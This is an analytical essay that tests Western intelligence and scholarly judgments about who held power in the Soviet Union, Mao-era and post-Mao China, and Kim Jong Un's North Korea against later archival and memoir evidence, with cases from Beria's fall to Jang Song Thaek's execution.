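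In 1958 Abbott Smith, a senior official in the CIA's Office of National Estimates, reviewed seven years of its work on the Soviet Union. He found that the office had "wholly failed to foresee" the East German riots of June 1953, the Austrian treaty, the Soviet arms deal with Egypt in 1955 and the upheavals in Eastern Europe in 1956. He thought the most important errors were all political and came from resisting the idea that the Soviet bloc could change. The estimators had formed a picture of the country, he wrote, and "whatever happened had to be made to fit into that picture". They had been right about the strength of party rule, the priority of heavy industry and the army, and the coming trouble with China. Smith still concluded it was better to err towards expecting too little change. Garthoff finds this surprising, because a professional should try not to lean either way.

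### Why Beria fell

Observers in 1953 worked out roughly when Beria fell, but they were much less successful at explaining why. The documents show that his colleagues agreed with most of his reforms, which counts against Deutscher's theory of a counterblow against reformers. When Beria complained that too few Ukrainians and Lithuanians held senior posts in their own republics, the Presidium endorsed his memoranda, and in June Khrushchev wrote a very similar one about Latvia. Deutscher's theory was still reasonable, since Beria had banned torture, released the accused doctors and proposed to let Soviet citizens live where they liked.

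After Beria's arrest, the leaders accused him of wanting to give up socialism in East Germany. Torigian reports that documents from before the arrest show Beria and Molotov holding similar positions on this subject, too. Aleksei Filitov, a Russian historian of Soviet policy on Germany, calls Molotov's later attack on Beria a "180-degree turn" from Molotov's own position. When the Central Committee charged Malenkov in 1955 with having supported Beria's German plan, it was probably repeating a charge that the leaders had exaggerated two years earlier.

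Beria's colleagues had stronger reasons to fear him. He ran the police, who guarded them and kept files on them, and he had arrested a former interrogator who could have testified against Malenkov and Khrushchev. Bulganin told the Central Committee that the Presidium had seized recordings of five of its members, himself included, though Beria denied ordering any eavesdropping. Because Beria commanded their bodyguards, the plotters did not trust a vote to remove him. They hid army officers near the meeting room to arrest him, held him in a bunker, and brought two tank divisions into Moscow. The tanks foreign diplomats noticed probably belonged to these divisions, so they were better evidence of how Beria fell than anything in the newspapers.

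### The attempt of 1957

In October 1957 Bohlen, who had recently left the Moscow embassy, wrote to a friend at the CIA about the failed attempt to remove Khrushchev that June. He concluded that collective leadership was real, that a dispute over policy had turned into a fight for power, and that there was no sign that anyone had used or threatened force. Torigian considers this "almost completely wrong".

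The transcripts show that Khrushchev's opponents complained mainly about his behaviour. He interrupted and insulted colleagues, announced policies before they had agreed to them, and in May had told a gathering of writers, many of them outside the party, that he and Molotov disagreed. In June a majority of the Presidium tried to abolish his post. Zhukov, by then defence minister, refused to accept the majority's decision and flew members of the Central Committee to Moscow in military aircraft. There he accused Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich, another of Stalin's old lieutenants, of having approved the execution of 38,679 people under Stalin. He also read out what the two had written on a condemned general's plea for his life, and members shouted "Butchers!"

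Although Zhukov helped Khrushchev win, he had suggested during the Presidium's meetings that the post of first secretary be replaced with a less powerful "secretary of general issues", which would have saved Khrushchev's career but ended his dominance. Khrushchev dismissed him four months after the victory.

Bohlen was partly right. A majority did form against Khrushchev, and several hundred officials did meet to settle the matter, neither of which could have happened under Stalin. But he missed the role of Zhukov, the soldier who made that meeting possible. If Zhukov had stayed neutral, Khrushchev would have lost, but until then the agenda and the voting would have looked much the same from outside.

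Historians are still revising their accounts of Khrushchev's victory. *She Saved Him*, a recent article, argues that Ekaterina Furtseva, the only woman in the leadership, played an unacknowledged part in it.

### Khrushchev's dominance and fall

Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates, held a milder view than the conflict model, in which rivals constantly limited Khrushchev. In December 1961 he argued that Khrushchev was under some political restraint because old-fashioned party officials were unlikely to be keen on his reforms or capable of carrying them out. The point was repeated in an estimate the following February. The Soviet records support this view better than the idea that a rival faction forced Khrushchev to change his policies. In May 1962, the Presidium approved his proposal to put nuclear missiles in Cuba despite Mikoyan's objection. A single case proves little, but this one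 fits the general pattern in the records. Khrushchev could get nearly any decision he wanted from the Presidium, but then had to rely on thousands of reluctant officials to carry it out.

Torigian (2022), in *'You Don't Know Khrushchev Well'*, uses newly available archival sources to argue that Khrushchev's removal in October 1964 was far from certain, although it later came to seem like the natural result of bad harvests and unpopular reorganisations. The plotters thought the move very risky, the timing mattered a great deal, and Khrushchev could have taken countermeasures. According to his son Sergei's memoirs, a former bodyguard of one of the plotters had warned the family weeks earlier, but Khrushchev went on holiday anyway. The head of the KGB had joined the plot, so Khrushchev could not rely on the security police to protect him.

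Unpopular policies probably still made it easier to recruit plotters. But if the outcome depended on whether one man took a warning seriously, even outsiders who understood Soviet politics very well could have failed to predict it. Toon's reply to the White House, that Khrushchev hadn't known either, was a better defence of the embassy than it sounds.

### Prestige, secrets and soldiers

Torigian draws a general theory from such cases. Many political scientists treat a one-party state as a kind of market, in which a leader wins by offering officials better policies or more patronage than his rivals do. This works only if the rules are clear and somebody impartial enforces them, and in his view neither was true in Moscow. He draws three conclusions:

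- Prestige, old grudges and compromising material win these struggles more often than policies or patronage do.
- Contestants do not campaign within a fixed electorate. They fight over which body gets to decide, as when Khrushchev had the Central Committee overrule the Presidium.
- The army and the police can choose which orders to obey, so whoever has their loyalty has an advantage that no count of votes will show.

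He calls these power struggles a "knife fight with weird rules", and he thinks the rules had some force. Leaders did not shoot each other in meetings, generals did not seize power from a united civilian leadership, losers nearly always submitted for the party's sake, and winners worked hard to make their victories look legal.

If Soviet leaders competed for support as in a market, Malenkov should have done well. He ran meetings politely, shared credit and promised people more food and clothing. Peasants called an overfilled glass of moonshine a "malenkovsky". At a private Presidium meeting in January 1955, Saburov accused him of "succumbing to parliamentary popularity", and within weeks Malenkov lost the post of prime minister. Elena Zubkova, a Russian historian whom Torigian cites, found no real disagreement of principle between Malenkov and Khrushchev.

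If this is right, Kremlinologists overrated policy partly because the regime encouraged them to. In CCP Watch's interview *Joseph Torigian on Elite Transitions in the USSR and the PRC* (2023), Torigian says that winners described their struggles as policy disputes because grudges, blackmail and ambition were harder to admit. Readers of *Pravda* therefore saw a biased sample of the reasons. An accusation about steel or East Germany would appear whether or not anyone had fought over it, so it is weak evidence that anyone had, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1.

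In a review of *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, Wemheuer objects mostly to its chapters on China, but two of his points also apply to the Soviet Union. He argues that people in a power struggle hide their differences for the sake of unity, so historians who find few open disagreements should not assume there were none. He also argues that Torigian sometimes takes participants' statements too literally. Some of Torigian's evidence that Beria agreed with his colleagues comes from letters and interrogations after Beria's arrest, when Beria had every reason to say so. Molotov's claims to have supported the condemnation of Stalin's crimes come partly from 1962, when he was trying to avoid expulsion from the party. The memoranda these men wrote before they lost power are much better evidence, and they generally support the same conclusions.

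Interests also mattered. Khrushchev had given the provincial secretaries on the Central Committee more control over budgets and appointments, and Torigian concedes that this supports the rival theory. But he argues that Khrushchev's policies were not an obvious way to win a vote, because his plan to break up the industrial ministries worried many committee members in Moscow.

### Gorbachev's selection and what followed

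In April 1982 a CIA paper named Kirilenko and Chernenko as the most likely successors to Brezhnev. Andropov moved from the KGB to the Secretariat immediately afterwards and became general secretary that November. Foreign observers did better with Gorbachev. When he visited London in December 1984, many newspapers were already calling him the heir apparent.

The minutes of the Politburo meeting of 11 March 1985 record that Gromyko proposed Gorbachev as general secretary and that everyone agreed. Kramer (2025), in *The Soviet system, the Soviet state, and Western expertise on the USSR*, nevertheless judges from evidence released since then that Gorbachev nearly lost to Grishin. The minutes can't settle this, because under democratic centralism they would have recorded a unanimous decision either way. They also record Grishin saying that the leaders had to some extent decided the matter the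 previous evening, when they chose Gorbachev to chair the funeral commission, so analysts had been right to watch those commissions.

Analysts who knew which leader had won could still misjudge what he would do. In November 1987 the CIA judged in a formal estimate that Gorbachev was convinced he had to change the system significantly. William Odom, the head of the National Security Agency, dissented, arguing that reform was a means of purging the party and that orthodox power politics explained it best. Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director, argued similarly in a memorandum that month and predicted that Gorbachev would probably be in power long after his adversaries had gone. Both men assumed that policy is mainly a means of defeating rivals, as Torigian's cases seem to suggest, and in Gorbachev's case this assumption misled them badly. Torigian's theory is about how leaders win, and a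 leader who wins through prestige and manoeuvre may still believe in his programme.

The agency's last major judgment was among its best. In April 1991 its analysts wrote that a coup against Gorbachev might occur and would probably fail. Hardliners attempted one that August and gave up within three days.

Kramer's verdict on Western experts is mixed. Nearly all of them failed to foresee how far and how fast the Soviet Union would change after 1985, and some had put too much weight on its stability. But he rejects the charge that most had failed to anticipate any change, and he points out that Gorbachev had not planned such radical reforms either. As early as the 1950s, many scholars with very little reliable information understood the system well enough that their books remain useful. Others were partly right for the wrong reasons. The French historian Hélène Carrère d'Encausse suggested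 in 1978 that the country might break up along the borders of its republics, but she expected the pressure to come from Muslim Central Asia. The Central Asian governments wanted to keep the union, and Ukraine's vote for independence in December 1991 ended it.

### How far the archives can settle it

Any comparison with the archives depends on which files are open. Kramer notes that in 1992 the Russian government denied general access to the Presidential Archive and the archives of the security police, foreign intelligence and military intelligence. Evidence is therefore thinnest on the services that matter most to Torigian's theory. Access to the other Moscow archives improved greatly between 2012 and early 2022, even as Russian politics became more repressive. Courts gave readers the right to photograph documents, and in 2015 two archives released millions of pages. Since Russia's full-scale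 invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western scholars have been unable to work safely in either country. They can still use the Baltic and Moldovan archives, published volumes, and copies that universities made earlier.

Officials also chose what to release. David Wolff, writing for the American Historical Association in 1999, described one large collection as probably genuine but selected to embarrass Gorbachev and the Communists. Even a genuine document can mislead. Chinese editors had published a telegram of 2 October 1950 in which Mao told Stalin that he would send troops to Korea. The Russian archives later turned out to hold a different telegram of the same date, saying that he would not. The Chinese text was in Mao's handwriting but was a draft that he apparently never sent.

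Some of the most important meetings left no reliable record. Historians have found no official transcript of the session at which the officers arrested Beria, and the participants contradict one another and sometimes themselves. Khrushchev said in his memoirs that a nervous Malenkov pressed a secret button to call in the officers before anyone had voted, but he told an adviser that he had proposed the arrest himself and that everyone had raised a hand. Malenkov's former assistant claimed that Khrushchev had been on Beria's side. Mikoyan should be an excellent witness because he sat in the Politburo from Stalin's time to Brezhnev's, but Wolff doubted that a man with his talent for survival would be fully candid.

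This evidence doesn't give a success rate for Kremlinology, because nobody has a full list of the forecasts analysts made. People remember striking successes, such as Rush's forecast about Khrushchev, and famous failures, and forget the rest. Even a full list would need careful scoring. Suppose an analyst had predicted every month from January 1948 to December 1991 that the top Soviet leader would still be in place at the end of the month. That analyst would have been wrong about seven times in 528, a success rate of almost 99%, without ever foreseeing a change of leader.

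## Who ruled China from the Cultural Revolution to Deng Xiaoping

China has never opened its party archives as Russia partly did. Historians checking old judgments about its leaders rely on memoirs, interviews and the work of Chinese party historians, who can't see the most sensitive files either. They have still used these sources to overturn several widely held views about Mao Zedong's last decade and the years after it.

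In 1966 Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, a campaign against officials he accused of leading China back to capitalism. Students organised as Red Guards attacked teachers, party secretaries and eventually the head of state, Liu Shaoqi, whom Mao had expected to succeed him. Lin Biao, the defence minister, became the new heir but died in 1971. Mao died in September 1976. A month later Hua Guofeng, a little-known official whom Mao had promoted, had Mao's widow and three of her allies arrested. By 1981 Hua had lost power to Deng Xiaoping.

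### What outsiders could read

Most Americans could not legally travel to China before the 1970s, so American analysts watched it from Washington and from Hong Kong, then a British colony. Alice Miller, who had spent 18 years in the US government, described their sources in *Valedictory* (2018). American and British monitors translated nearly every broadcast and newspaper article that bore on politics. Refugees in Hong Kong could describe conditions in their own towns but seldom knew much about the leaders in Beijing. Red Guards pasted up posters denouncing fallen officials, and a few Japanese reporters went out at night wearing miners' headlamps to copy them. The posters attacked Liu Shaoqi by name while the newspapers were still calling him "China's Khrushchev".

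The number of newspapers also fell from 343 in 1965 to 42 in 1970, and the number of magazines fell from 790 to 21, according to Chinese statistics that Miller cites. With so few publications, an analyst could read almost everything that mattered, but the same censors had approved nearly all of it.

American intelligence agencies have since released 71 of their formal estimates on China, covering 1948 to 1976. The Wilson Center's *Documents Detail US Intelligence on China During Mao Years* notes that the estimates show both the difficulties the agencies faced and the mistakes they made.

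### The two-line struggle

Party propaganda explained the purges as a "two-line struggle", in which Mao's revolutionary line had for years faced an organised rival programme led by Liu and Deng. Western scholars ignored its insults but often kept its outline, in which Mao and the radicals wanted upheaval and a group of practical administrators resisted them.

Frederick Teiwes and Warren Sun came to a different conclusion in *The Tragedy of Lin Biao* (1996). They argued that the first rule of politics under Mao was to follow his wishes as far as anyone could work them out. This was difficult because he changed his mind and often left his colleagues to guess. Those who guessed wrong looked like opponents to Mao, and later to foreign scholars.

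Liu's record fits this view better than it fits the two-line struggle. In his CCP Watch interview, Joseph Torigian points out that Liu persecuted a great many party members in a rural campaign shortly before the Cultural Revolution, which the leader of a moderate opposition would be unlikely to do. Deng's case is similar. Mao brought him back in the 1970s to repair the damage the Cultural Revolution had done. When colleagues asked Deng whether he was sure he understood what Mao wanted, he said he was. But he went further and faster than Mao liked, and Mao dismissed him again in 1976.

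A defender of this view could explain away almost any disagreement as a wrong guess about what Mao wanted. The best evidence against the view would be officials who kept organising support for a policy after Mao had clearly rejected it. Peng Dehuai, Lin's predecessor as defence minister, criticised Mao's economic policy in 1959 and lost his post for it, but he did so in a private letter to Mao rather than through an organised programme.

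### Lin Biao and the cancelled parade

On the evening of 21 September 1971, President Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, tried to work out by telephone what was happening in Beijing. Nixon was planning to visit China, so it mattered who would be in charge. The State Department's *Transcript of a Telephone Conversation Between President Nixon and the President's Assistant* and a memorandum that Kissinger finished that night show what they had noticed:

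- Chinese military aircraft had almost stopped flying more than a week earlier.
- The top military leaders had disappeared from view.
- Premier Zhou Enlai and the acting foreign minister were going about their business as usual.
- Beijing had cancelled the National Day parade on 1 October.

Time reported that workmen had almost finished the reviewing stand when preparations stopped, and that the Foreign Ministry had told resident diplomats, but not the Chinese public, about the cancellation.

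Kissinger weighed these signs sensibly. At first he gave little weight to the grounded flights, because Soviet aircraft in Siberia had stopped flying for two weeks in 1969 and nothing had followed. He took the cancelled parade more seriously because he knew of no Communist country that had ever called off such a celebration entirely. He had also heard that Mao's portraits were coming down, but he doubted that this meant Mao was dead, because any successor would want to build Mao up.

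The parade was strong evidence of a crisis but gave little indication of what the crisis was. The two men considered a Soviet attack, a coup by younger officers, and a purge by Zhou of the Cultural Revolution radicals. Neither mentioned Lin Biao. Kissinger did write in his memorandum that Lin might conceivably be ill or dead, but the next morning he told Nixon that the most likely explanations were that Mao was ill, which Kissinger did not believe, or that Zhou was carrying out a purge. In early November an aide confirmed that Lin had died in a plane crash in Mongolia.

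Kissinger was right that there had been a purge and that Zhou was on the winning side, but he misidentified the victims, although the missing soldiers should have been a clue. Some of his evidence may have been a cover story. One report said China was making urgent preparations for war, and the party was at first telling its own officials that the missing leaders were preparing against a Soviet threat.

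Readers could not date Lin's fall from the official press. He had not appeared in public since 3 June, but he was often ill. The army's anniversary editorial on 1 August was a better sign of trouble, because it omitted its usual quotation from him. But *People's Daily*, the party newspaper, advertised a set of photographs of Mao and Lin on 11 September and still called him "deputy leader" on the 16th, three days after his death. A provincial radio station mentioned him as late as 8 October.

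The CIA's *The Purge of Lin Piao's "Conspiratorial Clique"* (1972), which uses the older spelling of Lin Biao's name, accepted the party's case against him as "largely credible". In the CIA's reconstruction, Mao had lost confidence in Lin by early 1970. At a Central Committee meeting that summer, Lin and an ally tried to keep the post of head of state, apparently for Mao at first and later for Lin, but Mao refused. Lin then planned a coup, which probably included assassinating Mao, and fled towards the Soviet Union when it failed.

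The agency admitted that parts of the story were strange. Some versions had one assassination attempt, others three or five, and in nearly all of them nobody fired a shot. The plotters had left a trail that led straight back to Lin. If Mao had discovered an attempt on his life, he could have grounded Lin's plane with a telephone call, yet he left Lin free to use it. Refugees and travellers supplied many of the details, but they were repeating party briefings, so their accounts were not independent.

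The CIA reasoned in advance that if the party never executed the four generals closest to Lin Biao, it probably did not believe that they had plotted to kill Mao. In January 1981 a court sentenced all four to prison rather than death.

Soviet experts who had examined the bodies later confirmed that Lin was on board the plane. Teiwes and Sun accept that he died in the crash, but they reject most of the rest of the official account. In their account, he had little interest in politics, did not want to be Mao's heir, and never opposed Mao. His son Lin Liguo probably organised whatever coup plans existed, and Lin most likely knew nothing about them. The public learned of the supposed plan, "Project 571", from a document that officials had put together from confessions. According to one military historian, its name came from a scrap of paper with the number 571 in a circle. One of the four generals,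 Wu Faxian, reportedly said that he had invented parts of his testimony to please his interrogators.

Biographers at the time relied heavily on Lin Biao's speeches and articles, but other people wrote much of this material, including a famous 1965 essay on "people's war" published under his name. His private remarks are more useful. In the winter of 1966–67 he advised a friend who was about to fall from power to be "passive, passive and again passive", which does not sound like the advice of an ambitious man.

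This account explains the oddities that troubled the CIA better than the party's story does. If there had been no attempt on Mao's life, it is not surprising that he left Lin alone with a plane. But Teiwes and Sun also depend on interviews with unnamed party historians and on the memoirs of Lin's secretaries, at least one of whom had some sympathy for Lin. They call their interpretation tentative. It also does not easily explain why an innocent man would flee, though Lin might well have panicked or let his wife and son decide for him.

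In another CIA study, Philip Bridgham thought the main issue in the crisis was whether civilians or soldiers would control China. Teiwes and Sun find little sign that Lin or his generals wanted military rule, and they can't identify any developed policy that Lin held between 1966 and 1971. Teiwes acknowledges that he had earlier made some of the mistakes he criticises. Both he and Sun agree with the CIA that Mao ruled. Mao chose Lin, turned against him and brought him down, and no colleague could stop him.

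In August 1972, the CIA's *Missing Chinese Military Leaders* put the number of officers who had dropped out of sight at about 200. Several people on the agency's earlier list had just reappeared at the army's anniversary celebrations, but the agency added about as many others who had failed to appear there. At least some of the absences evidently had nothing to do with the purge.

### The Gang of Four

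Mao's wife, Jiang Qing, rose to the Politburo during the Cultural Revolution with three allies, Zhang Chunqiao, Yao Wenyuan and Wang Hongwen. Foreigners called them the radicals, and the party later denounced them as the Gang of Four.

Forecasters misjudged Chinese politics in early 1976. In 1972 the CIA had doubted that Mao could turn hard to the left again, but he now allowed a campaign against Deng. When Zhou died in January, many people expected Deng to become premier, but Hua was chosen instead. Brent Scowcroft, President Ford's national security adviser, told Ford that the choice had been unexpected in *Peking's Current Political Instability and Its Import for U.S.-PRC Relations* (Scowcroft, 1976). He sent Ford another memorandum, on China's leadership struggle, on 2 October, four days before the arrests. The Ford Presidential Library lists it, but archivists withheld the text on security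 grounds.

British officials made a better assessment on 10 September, the day after Mao died. They wrote that the radicals had depended heavily on his backing, had little support in the army, the government or the party machine, and would grow weaker the longer they waited. They also expected the army to support an effort to unite around Hua.

On 6 October soldiers of the Central Guard Unit, which protected the leadership, arrested all four. Word then spread that Hua would be party chairman, but observers did not know who was behind the appointment. According to a report of 14 October in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers, they first thought the radicals were pushing him forward. Within days they were treating the appointment as the result of a coup against the radicals.

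The political scientist Victor Shih, in a review of Torigian's book on these struggles, finds it persuasive that the four expected to share power with Hua and had no plan to replace him. If so, the party's later story of a conspiracy was no more reliable than its story about Lin. Shih also questions whether the four were simply helpless, since Zhang and Jiang were on good terms with Ding Sheng, who commanded the Nanjing military region. The book doesn't explain why this did not protect them. Ding may have been unable to help from Nanjing because guards in Beijing already had them in custody.

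The Gang of Four's power seems to have been overrated, at least in its ability to outlast Mao. While he lived, their power was real because they could appeal to him, and others had to assume that he might agree with them. Newspapers probably made them look stronger than they were. Yao Wenyuan supervised propaganda, so analysts who judged the radicals by the space their views received were measuring his control of the press, which did little to protect them when the Central Guard Unit arrested them in 1976.

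### How Hua lost to Deng

Hua now headed the party, the government and the Central Military Commission, a combination that even Mao had never held. Deng returned to office in July 1977, ranking below Hua in all three. But Hua gave up the premiership to Zhao Ziyang in September 1980 and the party chairmanship to Hu Yaobang in June 1981. Deng became chairman of the Military Commission but never took the top post in the party or the government.

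Torigian disputes the usual explanation that Hua was a rigid Maoist and Deng won because officials preferred his reforms. He argues that Deng's side exaggerated the differences afterwards to justify removing Hua. Dahl's test is useful here because it counts only decisions on which the two men wanted different things. The table draws on Torigian's interviews with CCP Watch and with the Democracy Paradox podcast, in the episode *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is*.

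| Decision | What Hua wanted | What Deng wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng's return, 1976–77 | To bring him back, but carefully | To return, probably sooner | Deng returned after nine months |
| First economic reforms | Major change | Major change | No contest |
| How leaders should decide | By consultation | One leader with the last word | Deng's way |
| Hua's posts, 1980–81 | Presumably to keep them | To remove him | Hua lost all three |

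Hua largely got his way on the timing of Deng's return. The economic reforms don't show which man had more power, because both wanted them. Deng prevailed on the other two issues, which were about who would hold power and how. The test therefore supports the view that Deng had more power than Hua by 1980, but not that he had won an argument about reform.

Four decisions are a small sample, and what Hua wanted is partly guesswork. Torigian also acknowledges that members of the elite disagreed about how far and how fast to reform. Hua and Deng might have come to disagree over policy in the later 1980s if Hua had stayed. But the claim that Hua opposed reform from the start looks wrong.

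Torigian offers several reasons for Deng's victory. Deng had helped to command the Huaihai campaign, one of the decisive battles of the civil war, and the generals respected him. Hua had joined the party much later and owed his rapid rise to the Cultural Revolution, which the old revolutionaries hated. Deng also worked around the rules, once meeting dozens of people about Hua's removal while Hua was abroad. Khrushchev had used his senior colleagues' pasts against them, but Hua could not do the same, because the veterans had been victims of the Cultural Revolution and his own past was awkward.

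According to Torigian, powerful people advised Hua to fight, but he did not want to put the party through another struggle. If this is true, Deng may not have had power over him in Bachrach and Baratz's sense, because Hua may have feared more for the party than for himself. Deng still had power over him by Nagel's definition, because Deng's wishes caused Hua to leave. However, the account of Hua's restraint comes partly from people close to him, who would naturally prefer it to one in which he had no chance of winning.

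### Deng's power in the 1980s

Foreign observers recognised that Deng was China's most powerful leader although others held the top titles. They were less accurate about how he ruled. Many credited him with replacing Mao's personal rule with regular procedures, but the Politburo Standing Committee, formally the centre of power, did not meet under Deng. Torigian says Deng did not want to give the other party elders a chance to speak.

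Kuo's *Elite Power Struggles After Stalin and Mao*, another interview with Torigian, describes how Chen Yun, one of the most senior elders, asked Zhao why there were no meetings. Zhao, then general secretary, replied that he was only a "secretary" and that Chen should ask Deng. In May 1989 Zhao told the visiting Mikhail Gorbachev that the party had decided to keep referring the most important questions to Deng. Deng also helped remove both general secretaries who served under him, Hu in 1987 and Zhao in 1989, which is better evidence of his power than the deference they showed him.

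*The Party's Interests Come First*, Torigian's 2025 biography of Xi Jinping's father, Xi Zhongxun, describes this arrangement as seen from just below the top. Xi Zhongxun helped Hu run the Secretariat in the 1980s. Because the Standing Committee was not meeting, the Secretariat made many decisions itself, and elders who felt left out turned against Hu. According to Torigian, Xi Zhongxun disliked Deng's autocratic tendencies and said the party must prevent another strongman like Mao. Yet neither he nor Chen ever directly challenged Deng, which Torigian attributes to fear of renewed chaos, the habit of obeying the leader, the ban on factions, and Deng's prestige and ties to the army.

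An outsider could easily have mistaken this obedience for agreement. Xi's case also suggests that a leader can have great power over people who think he has too much, if they think a fight would be worse.

### Miller's case for reading the official press

After 1979, foreigners could talk to Chinese officials, and Hong Kong magazines printed detailed "inside stories" about the leaders. Miller thinks analysts were wrong to abandon systematic reading of the official media for these new sources. The magazines often contradicted each other on basic facts, and their informants seem to have been officials too junior to know much. In her experience, people who said they knew what was happening at the top usually did not.

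She assumes that the leadership uses the public media to carry out its policies. Like Rush, she looks for departures from the usual wording, and she also considers how much authority each article carries. For years Chinese texts listed the "four modernizations" with agriculture first and industry second. In February 1981 industry moved ahead of agriculture everywhere. Nobody explained the change, but it was so consistent that it was clearly deliberate.

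Miller separates these media from "internal" publications for officials, which allowed more debate because fewer people could read them. The public media announced decisions after the argument was over, so they are good evidence of the official line but much weaker evidence of who had argued for what. She accepts that their content may be false but replies that it is at least authentic, whereas nobody can tell where a rumour began. Material can also appear late. According to a China Heritage essay, part of a revealing speech Xi Jinping gave in January 2013 was not published until 2019.

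She credits the method with detecting the split between China and the Soviet Union and the signals that preceded Nixon's visit. She also says analysts tracked how Deng captured the party's agenda at the Central Committee meeting of December 1978, but that success is less clear. If Torigian is right, Hua already shared much of that agenda, and analysts who relied on the official account accepted Deng's version of events along with the facts.

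The timing of a speech can help show whom it was aimed at. On 18 August 1980, Deng criticised the concentration of power in one person, and many readers still cite the speech as a promise of collective leadership. Torigian reads it as an attack on Hua, whose main claim to office was that Mao had picked him, partly because Hua gave up the premiership about three weeks later. An analyst in Hong Kong could have drawn the same inference that September from the text of the speech and the timing of Hua's departure.

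## Judgments about who rules North Korea

After Kim Jong Il died in December 2011, many observers expected someone without the top titles to run North Korea, as Deng Xiaoping had run China. The new leader, Kim Jong Il's son Kim Jong Un, was in his late twenties and had been in public life for little more than a year. His uncle by marriage, Jang Song Thaek, was 65 and had spent decades in the ruling Workers' Party.

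### The uncle behind the hearse

Five days after Kim Jong-il's death, Kirk and Coonan (2011), in *Uncle Jang emerges as real power in North Korea*, reported that South Korean analysts regarded Jang Song-taek as "the regent", who was telling his nephew Kim Jong-un what to do. A Reuters profile in the Taipei Times, *Accordion player could make North dance to his tune* (2011), called Jang the power behind the throne. *The Fall of Jang Song-taek*, in The National Interest, says people regularly discussed him as the core of a collective leadership, and some hoped he would be North Korea's Deng Xiaoping.

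Jang was a vice-chairman of the National Defence Commission, then the top state body, and he appeared in a general's uniform beside Kim Jong Il's coffin. At the funeral he walked directly behind Kim Jong Un alongside the hearse. A researcher quoted in Daily NK's *Kim Facing Unprecedented Stresses* said that, of the three top men in the procession, Kim was leaning most heavily on Jang. But *Uncle Jang, Power Behind the Throne*, a news story from that week, noted that Jang was only 19th on the official list of the funeral committee. The list followed formal rank, so it could not show influence that came from his marriage. Still, his place in the procession and his place on the list suggested different levels of power, and most observers relied on the one that fitted what they already believed.

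The procession turned out to be a poor guide to the future. CNAS's *Family troubles* (2013), from a Washington research institute, counted five of Kim's seven fellow escorts out of power within about two years. The two survivors were party secretaries in their eighties. (Some of the falls were mild. Kim Yong Chun, one of the five, was still voting from the front row when the Politburo expelled Jang.)

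38 North's *North Korea* (2013), an analysis by Alexandre Mansourov, lists three signs of Jang's decline that foreigners had discounted because they thought he was too powerful to be in trouble. Jang became head of a new sports commission in November 2012. He was absent from a meeting of top security officials in January 2013, and in May Kim sent Choe Ryong Hae as his first special envoy to China, although Jang had the Chinese connections. Mansourov collected these signs after Jang's fall, and the sports job could have been seen as an honour. But in December 2012 Mansourov had already written that Kim would use Jang for as long as he had to and then cut him off.

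On 3 December 2013 South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) told legislators that Jang had probably lost his posts. This was open to doubt because, as CNAS pointed out, he had already been reported demoted or dismissed several times. This time, however, there was a second sign, as state television had cut him out of old documentaries. On 8 December guards pulled him out of a Politburo meeting on camera, and on 13 December the state news agency, KCNA, announced his execution.

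Jang can't have been ruling North Korea as regent by the time Kim Jong Un had the power to have him shot, and was by then an adviser. He may well have had great influence in 2012, and if the Politburo's charges were true, he disobeyed an order from the supreme commander.

### The Organization and Guidance Department

A column in The Korea Times (2014) concluded that the purge had "finally put to rest" the idea that Kim was not in complete control. The purge ruled out only the version in which his uncle Jang was the ruler. Jang Jin-sung, an exiled poet and propagandist unrelated to the uncle, argued that the party's Organization and Guidance Department (OGD) had killed the uncle to tighten its grip, VICE News reported. The execution was about as likely under his theory as under Kim's personal rule, so it does not help choose between them.

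The department is the party's personnel office and has broad authority to ensure that the leader's decisions are carried out. Kim Jong Il made it the base of his power and filled it with people loyal to him. The Diplomat's *What the Debate Over Who Rules North Korea Really Shows* (2014) summarises the poet's claim that these officials stayed loyal to Kim Jong Il after his death and needed his son's signature only because the family name made their decisions legitimate. If that claim is right, even a large number of decrees signed by the son would not be evidence against the theory.

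Remco Breuker, who hosted a conference of exiled officials in the Netherlands that September, told Leiden University (2014) that their testimony was first-hand knowledge and no longer "guessing from the outside". That was fair for the OGD's methods under Kim Jong Il, but Jang Jin-sung had fled in 2004, seven years before Kim Jong Un took over. The exiles also disagreed with each other. Sino-NK's *Yongusil 46* (2014) records that two consecutive speakers firmly stated that Kim Jong Un headed the OGD himself, which is hard to reconcile with his being a puppet outside it.

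Korhonen (2014), in *Is He or Is He Not?*, used North Korean films to reach a conclusion similar to the poet's. In the broadcast of the 2014 New Year address, Kim was on screen for 135 seconds out of 26 minutes, and the rest showed a building. Kim had saluted the national anthem throughout 2012 but stopped in 2013, which Korhonen read as a demotion to civilian. This evidence is ambiguous, because Kim may have stopped saluting because he outranked everyone. Korhonen's observation that Kim never travelled abroad on state business or met foreigners for serious talks was more useful, because events could prove it wrong.

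In 2018, Kim went to Beijing to see Xi Jinping and then met the South Korean and American presidents. In Singapore he talked to Donald Trump with only interpreters in the room, and in Hanoi the next year he answered an American reporter's unscripted question. Officials ruling through a puppet would have had good reason to prevent both exchanges. NK News took the summits as proof that Kim is in control, but they don't rule out the possibility that he gained control between 2014 and 2018.

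Purges by the Organization and Guidance Department (OGD) are weaker evidence than they seem that it rules North Korea, because a dictator would also need an office to carry them out. The department was investigating the secret police when the state security minister was dismissed in 2017, according to BusinessLIVE's *North Korea dismisses its state security minister as more cracks show* (2017). A purge of the department itself is more informative. At a February 2020 meeting chaired by Kim, the Politburo punished corruption in the OGD's own network by dismissing Ri Man Gon and Pak Thae Dok as party vice-chairmen and disbanding the party committee of a training school. Ri was the department's director, and NK News' *Jo Yong Won, the mainstay of the Organization and Guidance Department* called the publicity highly unusual. A secretive department that ruled the country might remove its own director,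 but it would hardly need to disgrace him in the newspapers.

*A historical approach to the leadership of the Organisation and Guidance Department* takes the middle position that the Kim family, the OGD and the leader's Personal Secretariat rule as an alliance. But the paper assumes this at the outset, and an alliance could divide power among its members in almost any way.

### Deaths and executions

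Outsiders have trouble establishing even whether senior North Koreans are alive. Kim Jong Il died on the morning of Saturday 17 December 2011. South Korea's president visited Japan that weekend, and his intelligence chief and defence minister learned of the death when North Korean television announced it at noon on Monday.

It is not obvious what they should have noticed. Suppose a leader makes 150 reported appearances a year at random times. The chance that he makes none in any given two days is about 44%, so two days of silence are only about 2.3 times as likely if he has died as if he is alive. If a sick man of 70 has a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in those two days, the silence raises it to about 1 in 900.

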